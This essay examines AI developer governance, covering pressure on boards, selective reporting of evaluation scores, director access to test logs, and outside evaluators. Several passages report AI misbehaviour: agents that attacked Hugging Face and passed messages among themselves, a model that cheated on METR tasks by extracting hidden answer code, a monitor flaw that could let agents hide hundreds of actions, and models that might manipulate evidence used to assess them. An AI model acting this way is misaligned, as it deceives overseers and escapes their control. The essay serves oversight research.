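Investors have reason to prefer reassuring evaluation results, since a model that crosses a threshold may need expensive safeguards or a later launch. Their expectations of Anthropic are very high. Its revenue rose 45% in the third quarter of 2026, but Mowshowitz said this was not good growth, and the company's implied value on prediction markets fell by about 4%. If that growth disappoints investors, delaying a flagship model by several weeks could be costly.

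Falling share prices can affect managers even when shareholders have no power over them. Bergstresser and Philippon (2006), in *CEO incentives and earnings management*, calculated how strongly chief executives' pay depended on the share price:

incentive ratio = gain from a 1% rise in the share price / (that gain + salary + bonus)

Companies with higher ratios had larger discretionary accruals, the suspect part of reported profit. In years when accruals were high, chief executives exercised unusually many options, and they and other insiders sold large numbers of shares. Fast-growing companies often pay in shares and have unusual accruals for honest reasons, which could explain the first result. The sales are harder to explain innocently, though insiders might sell simply because the price is high.

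Lichtenberg puts each Anthropic co-founder's holding at about 240 million shares. At $83 a share, a 1% rise adds roughly $200 million to the value of Dario Amodei's stake. He was paid nearly $18 million in 2025, mostly in stock and options. Even counting all of that as salary, his incentive ratio is about 92%. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Without the pledged shares, his ratio would still be about 69%.

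The value of the founders' stakes also changes quickly. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and closed at $88.91 on the second, according to Zinner. Each founder's stake fell by about $5.4 billion between those two prices. Amodei said on the day of the listing that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure". He may mean it, but he would need to ignore very large sums of money to keep that promise.

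Business partners can also apply pressure without votes. Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4% after the listing, before the sale of some extra shares, and both hold Class N shares. Suppliers have more influence through contracts, which set financing conditions and the consequences of unpaid rent. According to Zinner, Anthropic had about $900 billion of long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due within twelve months. He adds that the existence of these contractual rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

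Such commitments make it expensive to delay a model, because the company has to pay whether or not it is selling the model. But investors also provided the money that makes a delay affordable. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, more than enough to cover those twelve months of commitments. A private company that has to impress investors again in the spring might be under more pressure than a listed one with plenty of cash.

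Investors have their own reasons to want candour. They cannot price a risk that managers conceal, and they lose money if a hidden weakness leads to a disaster, a ban or a lawsuit. Large pension and index funds have a broader interest because they own shares in most big companies. Even if an AI-enabled cyberattack increased one developer's sales, it could damage hundreds of other companies in the same portfolio.

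Shareholder activists tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times. It might have saved money by listening earlier, although activists who propose such resolutions often have moral as well as financial motives. Other shareholders may have been content while profits were rising.

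Anthropic's listing also suggests that investors tolerate general warnings. Its prospectus mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", yet Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report that investors wanted to buy nearly seven times as many shares as were available. However, investors might infer from a high score on a virology test that next month's model will be late, which they cannot infer from a general warning about humanity. Mowshowitz thought that the prospectus understated both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, as one would expect if the company was trying to please investors.

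A large investor may want to know about a risk without wanting the public to know. It may prefer a private briefing followed by a quiet fix to a frank system card that customers and regulators can read. Investors also have limited reason to care about harm to outsiders if the company never has to pay for it.

Investors are most likely to help a safety committee when a hidden evaluation result could later cost the company a lot of money, for example if its model attacks customers' computers. They are less likely to help when disclosure would mainly benefit people outside the company. How much investors could lose also depends on the company's liability for misleading them.

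### What founders want from it

Founders can protect directors from investors. Anthropic's founders have much less to fear from a falling share price than managers whom shareholders can replace, so they could support a board that published a damaging result. Under them, Anthropic has also given up some revenue by limiting access to its Mythos Preview model for safety reasons, and by choosing not to develop image or video generation so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. These decisions are evidence of restraint, but they do not show whether the company would be candid about test results.

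The same protection leaves no one to overrule the founders if they are wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reported that Dario Amodei owned about 2% of the company. Judging by Lichtenberg's figures, the seven co-founders own about a tenth of it. They control most of the general vote, but other shareholders would bear most of the financial loss if the founders hid a problem that later came out.

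A founder may also want good results for reasons other than money. Altman received no shares in OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, but he has spent years building the company and making promises about it. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a more careful company, so a report that its safeguards had failed would hurt their reputation more than that of a developer that had promised less. This risk gives them a strong reason to prevent failures, but also a reason to see an ambiguous result as minor.

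Belief in a race could have a similar effect. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core plan as using its models to build better models, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if this doesn't work. A founder who sincerely thinks those rivals are less careful can regard any delay as dangerous. In the earlier example, he might publish only the 52 and believe he had made the world safer, while an investor who wanted to hide the 63 would know why he wanted to.

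Seven people control Anthropic, which offers some protection against one founder's mistake. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that any four of them can direct the Class F vote, so Dario Amodei cannot do it alone. If they cannot form a majority, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. But the seven have worked together closely since before they left OpenAI, and two are siblings, so they may not question one another as strangers would. A founder who quits can also lose the right to take part in the vote, which is a reason not to quit in protest.

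Directors can more easily resist a founder if someone else decides whether they keep their seats. A Meta director who insisted on publishing a bad result would need Zuckerberg's support at the next election. A director elected by Anthropic's Trust would need the support of its trustees, who are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The trustees would have to know about the result before they could support the director over it.

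## How much of the evaluation data do directors see?

Directors cannot object to a test result they have not seen, even if they are protected from removal. The information they receive can range from a half-hour presentation by an executive to the log of every evaluation run.

### Four levels of access

At the lowest level of access, managers brief the directors. In the earlier example, the briefing could be as short as a statement that the model is below High after expert review. Directors can ask questions, but the people who prepared the briefing answer them.

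At the second level, directors read the full internal report, such as OpenAI's Capabilities Report, before anyone shortens it for the public. They can compare it with the draft system card and see what management has cut or softened. But they still depend on what the evaluation team chose to report. If the team reported only the 52, the two documents would match and directors wouldn't notice the omission.

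The third level is the raw evaluation data. Directors, or someone working for them, can count the runs, check which model version each one used, and read the answers. They would find the 63, and if a developer had tried six prompt set-ups and published only the lowest score, they would also find the other five scores.

The fourth level is the power to order a new test. Directors may be able to see from the logs that the model ran out of space on its longer answers, but they would need a new test to find out how it would have scored with more. They would also need one to learn about anything that hasn't been tested.

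The entries in the table are rough judgments, based on the assumptions that each level includes the ones before it and that directors also see a draft of what the company will publish.

| Kind of selective reporting | Briefing | Full internal report | Raw data | Power to order a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording more reassuring than the results | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A threshold moved after the result | Sometimes | Usually | Usually | Usually |
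| An average that hides bad cases | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Tests on a weaker version of the model | Rarely | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Runs left out | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes, if the logs are complete | Yes, if the logs are complete |
| Too little elicitation | Rarely | Sometimes | Often | Yes |
| No test of a dangerous ability | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes |

Logs are not always complete. A tester can try a few prompts before the official run without recording them. Records also disappear by accident. Not For Private Gain reports that before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they crashed an internal service they had been using to exchange messages. OpenAI wiped the messages when it rebuilt the service.

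### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

OpenAI's clearest commitment to its safety committee is that company leaders will brief it on the evaluations for major releases, which is the lowest level. OpenAI also promised the committee regular reports on technical assessments, which might reach the second level, depending on whether directors get the evaluation team's own report or a version written for them. In 2024, the committee reviewed both the test results for the o1 model and OpenAI's criteria for launching it.

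In May 2026, Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that, apart from formally requesting two delays, the committee had often "asked for more data prior to final review", which had also held up models. This is the best public evidence that its members do not simply accept a briefing. However, Not For Private Gain quotes testimony that does not specify whether "data" meant raw logs, another table or a new test.

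The committee might see more of the evaluation data through the nonprofit's right of access to the for-profit company's models and employees. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) bars the company from ending this arrangement without the nonprofit's written consent. But any access to research must preserve the value of the company's intellectual property, which managers could cite as a reason to withhold some material.

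The nonprofit would also need someone to interpret the logs, because the right to see them is much less useful if everyone who can interpret them works for management. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, indicated at the trial that the nonprofit had no staff dedicated to AI safety research. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the for-profit company "ensures safety".

Anthropic's directors get the second level of access, though usually after the decision. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company's experts draft a risk report and ask colleagues to look for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, then send it to the board and the Trust with the colleagues' comments. The comments may be more useful to a director than the report, because a colleague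 might have asked why the first run stopped at 52.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust receive every risk report, including those they do not have to approve. The reports come out every three to six months, not with each new model. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the procedure for informing directors in its Responsible Scaling Policy covers only the risk reports, so it is unclear what directors see before an ordinary system card comes out.

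The Trust has the powers over external reviews that *The Filing* described, which Anthropic added in April 2026. The reviewers receive an almost unredacted report and can say publicly that it contains too little information to assess the risks. They can ask follow-up questions, but the policy gives them no right to see the logs or test the model. The Trust's power is therefore weaker than the power to order a new test.

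Anthropic staff can bypass much of management by anonymously reporting suspected breaches of the policy, and the board gets a quarterly update on these reports. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one of its recipients must be a director. An engineer who thought a risk report had improperly left out the 63 could use this channel.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said publicly whether its directors see raw evaluation data. The rules on risk reports and governance in Anthropic's policy do not mention such access, and the documents that define the powers of OpenAI's committee are not public.

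### Why a strict board may learn less

Directors could ask for more information, but a chief executive who expects them to use it against him has a reason to give them less. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models this problem mathematically, with a board that both advises and monitors the chief executive.

The company has to choose a project. The chief executive knows things about the business that the directors do not, and he would like a somewhat different project from the one that is best for shareholders. If he shares what he knows, the directors can give him better advice. But they can also judge the project better, so they have more reason to monitor him closely and make the decision themselves. More independent directors are more likely to do so.

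In a simplified version, the chief executive shares his information if

V > L × (p₁ − p₀)

V is the value of the directors' advice to him, and L is his loss if they overrule him. They overrule him with probability p₁ if he shares the information and p₀ if he does not.

Suppose an executive gains 10 from the board's advice and loses 40 if the board overrules him. With a friendly board, sharing information raises the probability of being overruled from 5% to 20%. That is an average loss of 6, less than he gains from the advice, so he shares. With a strict board, sharing raises the probability from 10% to 50%, an average loss of 16, so he keeps quiet. The strict board then overrules him only 10% of the time, half as often as the friendly board, because it doesn't know enough to act.

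Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders can sometimes do better with a board that is friendly to management, because a chief executive may withhold information from a strict one, though some might still tell it everything out of honesty or fear of being caught. Their model fits some of what happened at OpenAI before November 2023. The directors could dismiss Altman, but McCauley testified that they lacked "a high degree of confidence that we were informed", according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*.

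The problem may be worse for safety reports than for ordinary business decisions. A chief executive entering a new market may want the directors' advice, but he hardly needs their help to decide which test scores to publish. V is therefore close to zero, and even a fairly friendly board may be told little. Appointing a director with useful expertise could raise V. Christiano, for example, might be able not only to object to a fault but also to tell OpenAI's researchers how to fix it.

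In the model, the chief executive controls what the directors learn. A friendlier board is one solution, but another is to send every test log to the safety committee automatically, so that he cannot choose what to disclose. Managers could still run fewer tests or write less down, so the committee would also need a say in which tests take place.

### Do outside directors help when information is costly?

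Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) tested a related idea in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* Like Armstrong and colleagues, they used the American reforms after Enron, but compared changes in company performance, such as profit relative to assets.

The researchers used stock analysts to estimate how hard each company was for an outsider to understand. They counted the analysts who followed the company and measured how much their profit forecasts disagreed and how far the forecasts were from the actual results. If people who study a company for a living cannot predict its profit, a part-time director will probably struggle to understand it too.

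On average, the additional outside directors made little difference, but performance improved at companies that were easy to understand and worsened at those that were hard to understand. Chen and colleagues' results for earnings management fit part of this pattern.

The study is a limited guide to safety committees. It measured business performance, and a company can do well while publishing flattering reports. Analysts also tend to follow large, established companies, which may differ from others in ways that affect what a new director can achieve. The measure captures what outsiders know, so a company that few analysts follow might still give its directors excellent information.

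Still, the study is a reason not to appoint outsiders and then leave them to rely on briefings. The number of analysts following Anthropic will not help much here, since they study its revenue and costs, and few of them could say how many attempts a model had at a virology question. How easily a safety committee can get information depends mostly on the company, which can help by providing logs and someone to explain them.

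### A director's right to inspect company records

Section 220(d) of the Delaware General Corporation Law lets a director examine the company's books and records, without waiting for managers to offer information, for a purpose reasonably related to the director's position. If the company refuses, the director can go to the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, where the company has to prove that the purpose is improper. Checking the accuracy of a system card before publication looks like a proper purpose.

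In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the court described a director's right to information as essentially unfettered. The case concerned legal advice that a company had withheld from a director. The court listed three situations in which a company may withhold such advice: the director agreed to it in advance, the board openly formed a committee without the director, or the director and the company had clearly become opponents. The last exception could matter to a director in a bitter dispute over a safety report.

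A director's right to inspect company records is of limited use. It covers only existing records, so a director cannot use it to order a new test. The director also has to suspect that something is missing, and then risk a public quarrel with the people who may decide whether the director stays on the board. The court handles these cases faster than most litigation, but a model could easily be on sale before the court rules. The court can also attach conditions to the inspection.

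It is also uncertain whether test logs count as books and records. In 2025, Delaware defined the term as a list of mostly formal documents, such as minutes and board papers, to limit shareholder requests. A company might argue that the same list applies to directors' requests, in which case it would exclude the logs.

At OpenAI, the directors best able to understand the logs seem to have the weakest legal right to see them. The statute lets directors inspect the records of the company on whose board they sit. Kolter and Christiano are directors of the nonprofit but only observers at the for-profit company, which runs the tests, so they would probably have to rely on contracts between the two organizations. Committee members who sit on both boards could use the statute. Anthropic's trustees are not directors of the company, so their access to evaluations depends mainly on its policy.

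### What data monitoring committees see in clinical trials

In medicine, outsiders sometimes see results before the company does. In a blinded drug trial, the patients, their doctors and the sponsor (usually the company that makes the drug) do not know who is getting the drug and who is getting the comparison treatment. But someone has to notice if the drug is killing people, so many large trials have a data monitoring committee of independent doctors and statisticians.

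A statistician outside the sponsor's trial team prepares the results for each group, and the committee discusses them in private. It then recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on these committees (2006) advises withholding the interim comparisons from the sponsor, because a company that knew the early results might change the trial to suit them.

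In December 2006, the committee monitoring a trial of Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib found that 82 patients taking it with a standard medicine had died, compared with 51 taking the standard medicine alone. The trial had about 15,000 patients. The committee recommended stopping the trial, and Pfizer ended it and dropped the drug.

A 2021 case is closer to the problem of a flattering system card. AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in an American trial. The trial's independent monitoring committee, which had seen more recent figures, told the company and the US government it was concerned. Within a day, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases said publicly that the company might have given "an incomplete view of the efficacy data". Two days later, AstraZeneca published an updated figure of 76%. The correction was small, but it came quickly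 because the committee had seen the fuller data and a government institute was willing to make the committee's concern public.

A safety committee at an AI developer could copy several of these arrangements. Its members could have relevant expertise, someone outside the evaluation team could prepare the results for them, and the company could fix the rules for interpreting the scores in advance. Data monitoring committees also show that part-time outsiders can use detailed results without running the study. They usually work from tables that a statistician has prepared and ask for more detail when something looks wrong.

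The comparison with drug trials is weaker on secrecy. A drug company can wait for the results because its staff do not need to know who received the drug. Hiding the results from AI testers would make elicitation worse, because they need to see a model's failures as they go to find better prompts. The engineer in the example could raise the length limit only because he had noticed that the answers were too long.

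However, a developer could still hide the results of the final round. To prevent this, someone who reports to the safety committee could run the testers' strongest set-up on fresh questions and give the score to the directors shortly before management. Management could then no longer discard the run without the directors knowing. This would not help if the testers had chosen a weak set-up, so the directors would still need the earlier logs to check that choice.

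A drug trial also has a written protocol, a comparison group and one main outcome, such as deaths. An AI evaluation may change from week to week, and the harm it is meant to help prevent can't be counted during the test. A data monitoring committee normally only makes recommendations. OpenAI's committee has more power because it can stop a release, but as far as the public knows, it does not have the same independent view of the results.

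### Objections to giving directors the raw data

The most obvious objection to having directors read all the evaluation data is its volume. If testers ask a model 100 questions, and run each question ten times in each of six set-ups, they produce 6,000 transcripts. At five minutes per transcript, a director would need 500 hours to read them all, or about three months of full-time work.

Directors do not need to read every transcript. To find runs that the company left out, they need a list of every run with its date, model version, set-up and score. To look for other faults, they can have someone read a random sample of transcripts. If the model ran out of space in 5% of the transcripts, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one such case. Reading the sample would take five hours.

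AI could help with the rest. Anthropic plans to collect logs of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, including its own models. A similar system could look for test runs missing from a system card. But Anthropic also warns in its policy that capable models might one day manipulate the evidence used to assess them, so a person should still check a sample.

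The technical difficulty of the evaluation data is a more serious problem for directors than its volume. In May 2026, a team at OpenAI noticed that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but did not understand how important this was. If specialists can overlook such a warning, part-time directors can too. Checking whether a system card matches the results is easier, but even that takes expertise. An internal audit unit or an outside assessor could review the results for directors, as long as management does not control what the reviewer reports.

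Another objection is that raw data may leak. Some transcripts contain dangerous advice, and outside directors often have other jobs. *Not For Private Gain* points out that two directors who joined OpenAI's boards in 2026 run companies that are significant customers, and a customer could profit from knowing about an unreleased model.

These are good reasons to limit access to a few people and let them read the most sensitive files only on the company's premises, but weaker reasons to refuse access altogether. Anthropic's policy requires the company to share its final, unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, so a few directors would add little to that risk. Raw transcripts are more sensitive than the reports, but a director can usually check the number of runs and the scores without seeing the dangerous answers.

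Access would also let directors check the company's redactions. Anthropic's first risk report listed one appendix in the table of contents only as redacted. There may be a very good reason for this, but directors would need to read the appendix to judge it.

Finally, directors with this much access might end up managing the tests. A director who chooses the prompts has helped produce the score and can no longer judge it independently. Requests for data also take time, as Kolter's testimony shows, and staff who expect directors to second-guess every run may become too cautious to try anything unusual.

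This argument is stronger against the fourth level of access than against the third, since reading a log does not change the test. Even at the fourth level, directors can choose the question and leave the method to others. For example, they might ask whether the model would score above 60 with longer answers, without specifying how to write the prompts.

Directors could also misuse the power to order tests. A committee that wanted the launch as much as management did could keep asking for new runs until one scored below the threshold. The company should therefore log and report the tests that directors order along with all the others.

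## Does it matter who hires the people who check the results?

Part-time directors who receive a developer's test logs need someone to read the logs and perhaps repeat a test. If management picks and pays that person, they have much the same reason as the company's own staff to avoid reporting an unwelcome score. A field experiment in India measured how much this kind of dependence can distort reports, and how much a different way of hiring checkers helps.

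### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory normally hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and reports to the factory and the state regulator (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

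Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. At that price, some auditors were probably skipping some measurements, even though the regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

The experiment covered 473 factories in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system for two years. They chose an auditor at random for each of these factories, so the factory could not pick a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), whatever the readings showed. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat one in five of the auditor's measurements, at the same places and usually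 within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

The colleges also checked some factories in the ordinary system, without telling the auditors. For particulates (dust and soot from boilers), the auditors had reported that 93% of the factories were within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract the regulator's attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory complied.

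Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they too reported more pollution at the factories assigned to them by lottery, so better auditors alone do not explain the result. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of the auditors' particulate readings fell in the narrow band, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

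About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. The dirtiest factories improved most, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for them.

The experiment cannot show which part of the new system helped most, because every factory under that system got the lottery, the central payment, the higher fee, the repeat checks and, later, the accuracy bonus. Duflo and colleagues have some weaker evidence that the bonus helped on its own. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. If nobody repeats the measurements, a factory can bribe an auditor it did not choose. If factories still hire the auditors, an auditor who expects repeat checks may still want a reputation for leniency. An AI developer that copied only one part therefore could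 not count on an improvement close to 80%.

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors, and AI evaluations are harder to compare than pollution readings. Two teams that measure the same chimney should get similar readings, but two honest evaluators might get 52 and 63 from the same model because one is better at drawing out its abilities. A repeat test that disagreed with the first would therefore not show that anyone had cheated. Gujarat's regulator also acted against polluters, cutting off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories in the year before the study. A safety committee would have to impose a similar consequence itself, for example by delaying a release.

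### Credit ratings and company accounts

The same conflict exists in financial markets. A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower often pays for the rating. Strobl and Xia (2011), in a study that Duflo and colleagues summarise, compared the ratings that two agencies gave to the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The gap between the two ratings was wider where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

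This is a good design because both agencies were judging the same company, so differences between borrowers cannot explain the gap. Any difference in the agencies' methods would not by itself make the gap grow with the amount of business at stake. But without random assignment, some other difference between the companies that brought the agency more business and the rest could explain that pattern.

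The Sarbanes-Oxley Act dealt with this conflict in company accounts by changing who hires the auditor. Before 2002, managers at many American companies in practice chose the auditor, negotiated the fee and bought other services from the same firm. If the auditor objected to the accounts, the managers who had prepared them could take all that work away. Arthur Andersen, for example, sold Enron consulting services as well as auditing its accounts.

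The Act made the audit committees of listed companies directly responsible for appointing the auditor, setting its pay and overseeing its work. The auditor reports to the committee, which also settles disagreements between the auditor and management. So the finance chief in the earlier example, who wants to keep $40 million of doubtful accruals, can no longer threaten to replace an auditor who questions them. The committee can also pay for a more thorough audit than management would have chosen, which is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that companies with newly independent boards paid higher audit fees.

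This goes less far than the Gujarat experiment, because the company still pays the auditor and the committee still chooses it. It works only if the committee wants accurate accounts. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission told Congress that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but the Act did not require it. The Gujarat evidence suggests that such a rule would not have been enough on its own. Factories there already had to change auditors after three years, but a lenient auditor could move on to another factory.

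A safety committee could have the same power over external evaluators. It would choose the evaluator, agree the budget and receive the report no later than management. If the evaluator recorded a score of 63 on the laboratory test, the directors would receive it without it first passing through the evaluation team, the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive.

### Schuett's case for internal audit

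Directors could also rely on people inside the company who do not answer to management. Schuett bases his proposal for an internal audit unit on the Three Lines Model, a common way to divide responsibility for risk, especially in finance. The first line builds the product and manages its risks. The second line gives expert help, but also monitors and challenges the first. The third line, internal audit, takes no part in the core work and tells the board whether the other two are doing their jobs.

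At an AI developer, the people who train and test a model would be the first line, and a body like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would roughly correspond to the second. Internal auditors would mostly check procedures rather than repeat the virology test. They could check whether the testers logged every run, whether they followed their own rule for discarding runs, and whether the system card matched the log. In the earlier example, these checks would probably reveal the missing score.

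Internal auditors also have some advantages over outsiders. They work at the company all year and can ask questions without negotiating a confidentiality agreement each time. Schuett suggests that they could be a contact point for whistleblowers, so the engineer who knew about both runs could tell someone who reports directly to the board.

Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. The evidence is mostly correlational, and well-run companies may be more likely to invest in internal audit. Griffin and Tang (2011) provide some indirect support from a single credit rating agency. They found that the agency's internal surveillance team judged complex bundles of loans more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them, and that the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Both teams had the same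 employer, so the surveillance team's greater distance from customers may explain its accuracy, though it may also have had better information.

Schuett admits that internal audit has three limits. It adds friction, which matters at a company that may release several models a year. Senior managers can take control of the audit unit, so that it tells the board what the managers want. The unit's effectiveness also depends on whether its staff can recognise bad practices.

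Capture is the most serious of these problems for disclosure. The company pays its internal auditors, perhaps partly in stock, and they may want a job in management later. To reduce this risk, the board, not the chief executive, should appoint the head of internal audit, set that person's pay and approve any dismissal. The unit should also send its reports to the safety committee without letting managers edit them, though managers could add a reply. The problem of skill is harder to solve. The people best able to spot weak elicitation probably work on the evaluation team already, so a developer that recruited them as auditors would be asking them to judge their former colleagues.

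### Outside evaluators before November 2026

Outside organisations have tested OpenAI's models for years. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it reports findings from this testing in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves the company to decide which findings are relevant.

One of these organisations is METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows what an outsider can add. METR (2026) tried to measure the length of tasks the model could complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a person would need. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted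 them as successes. It published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. A developer that published only the 11-hour figure would have made its model look much less capable.

METR disclosed that it had signed a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post. It said it had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

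The inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face was more thorough. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and that its staff answered their questions. No law required the company to do this, and Platformer called it voluntary.

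The investigators had seven questions to answer and mostly studied a single week. Their remit did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident or its plans to prevent another. They could not query the model that had caused most of the damage, because OpenAI had withdrawn it even from its own researchers. They did not see OpenAI's own report on the attack before it was published, and they had no mandate to check it. They therefore gave an independent account of the agents' behaviour but did not audit OpenAI's disclosure.

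OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. To protect themselves, the investigators stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text noted it. They also edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. Such feedback can correct mistakes, but a company that can influence emphasis can make a report less alarming without removing any facts.

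Readers on the forum LessWrong disagreed about the value of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. One refused to call it independent because the investigators' future access depended on OpenAI's goodwill. Another pointed out that OpenAI had planned for a two-day visit, then invited them back twice when the data proved inadequate. The report was also embarrassing for OpenAI, which is some evidence that the company's control over access did not produce a whitewash.

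In a second project, from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. The researchers worked under escort on devices that never left the building, with access to internal code and some technical staff. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors.

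OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and this time the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI said it had fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. Some secrecy was reasonable, since a full description of an unfixed weakness would have helped attackers. But that does not justify keeping the full report from directors, and a safety committee could have asked the evaluators to test the fixes.

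### The promise of embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same level of access as employees. On 12 September, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi goes through the terms, which differ considerably between the four.

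Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will examine whether training has encouraged models to work secretly against the company, whether strong tests bring out such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI would detect it. In the first stage, Apollo will get selected models (including unreleased ones), relevant training data and test results, and records of behaviour that the monitoring systems have flagged.

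METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run and sample the training records and intermediate versions of the model. OpenAI acknowledged that this was narrower than the survey METR had proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. The two have provisionally agreed on a wider test of the monitoring system, but not on the test's scope.

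Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on models late in their development. This project addresses selective reporting most directly, because it could reveal that a reassuring result came from a weak set of tests. But Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organizations also plan a second project of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

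Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it might still sell itself to OpenAI one day, which makes it an awkward choice to check OpenAI's work.

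Apollo has negotiated some useful protections for its two public reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. It faces tighter limits on publishing what it learns from conversations. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that the team stopped a test after an early score of 52. Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions.

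The table compares OpenAI's control over these outsiders with the position of a listed company's auditor and of an internal audit unit set up as described above.

| Checker | Who picks it? | Who pays? | Who can end the work? | Who can edit the report? | Does the report go straight to the board? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed company's auditor | Audit committee | The company; the committee sets the fee | Audit committee | The auditor | Yes, to the audit committee |
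| Internal audit | The board appoints its head | The company; the board sets the head's pay | The board must approve dismissal of its head | Internal audit | Yes |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | METR and Redwood took no payment; OpenAI provided computing | OpenAI, by withdrawing access | The authors, but OpenAI could redact non-public information | Not known |
| METR and Redwood on monitoring | OpenAI | METR takes no fee for such work; Redwood not known | OpenAI, by withdrawing access | The authors, but OpenAI could redact the public summary | The company got the full report; the board's access is not known |
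| The four embedded organisations | OpenAI | METR takes no fee for such work; the others not known | OpenAI can decline to renew | The organisations, but OpenAI can redact confidential information | Not known |

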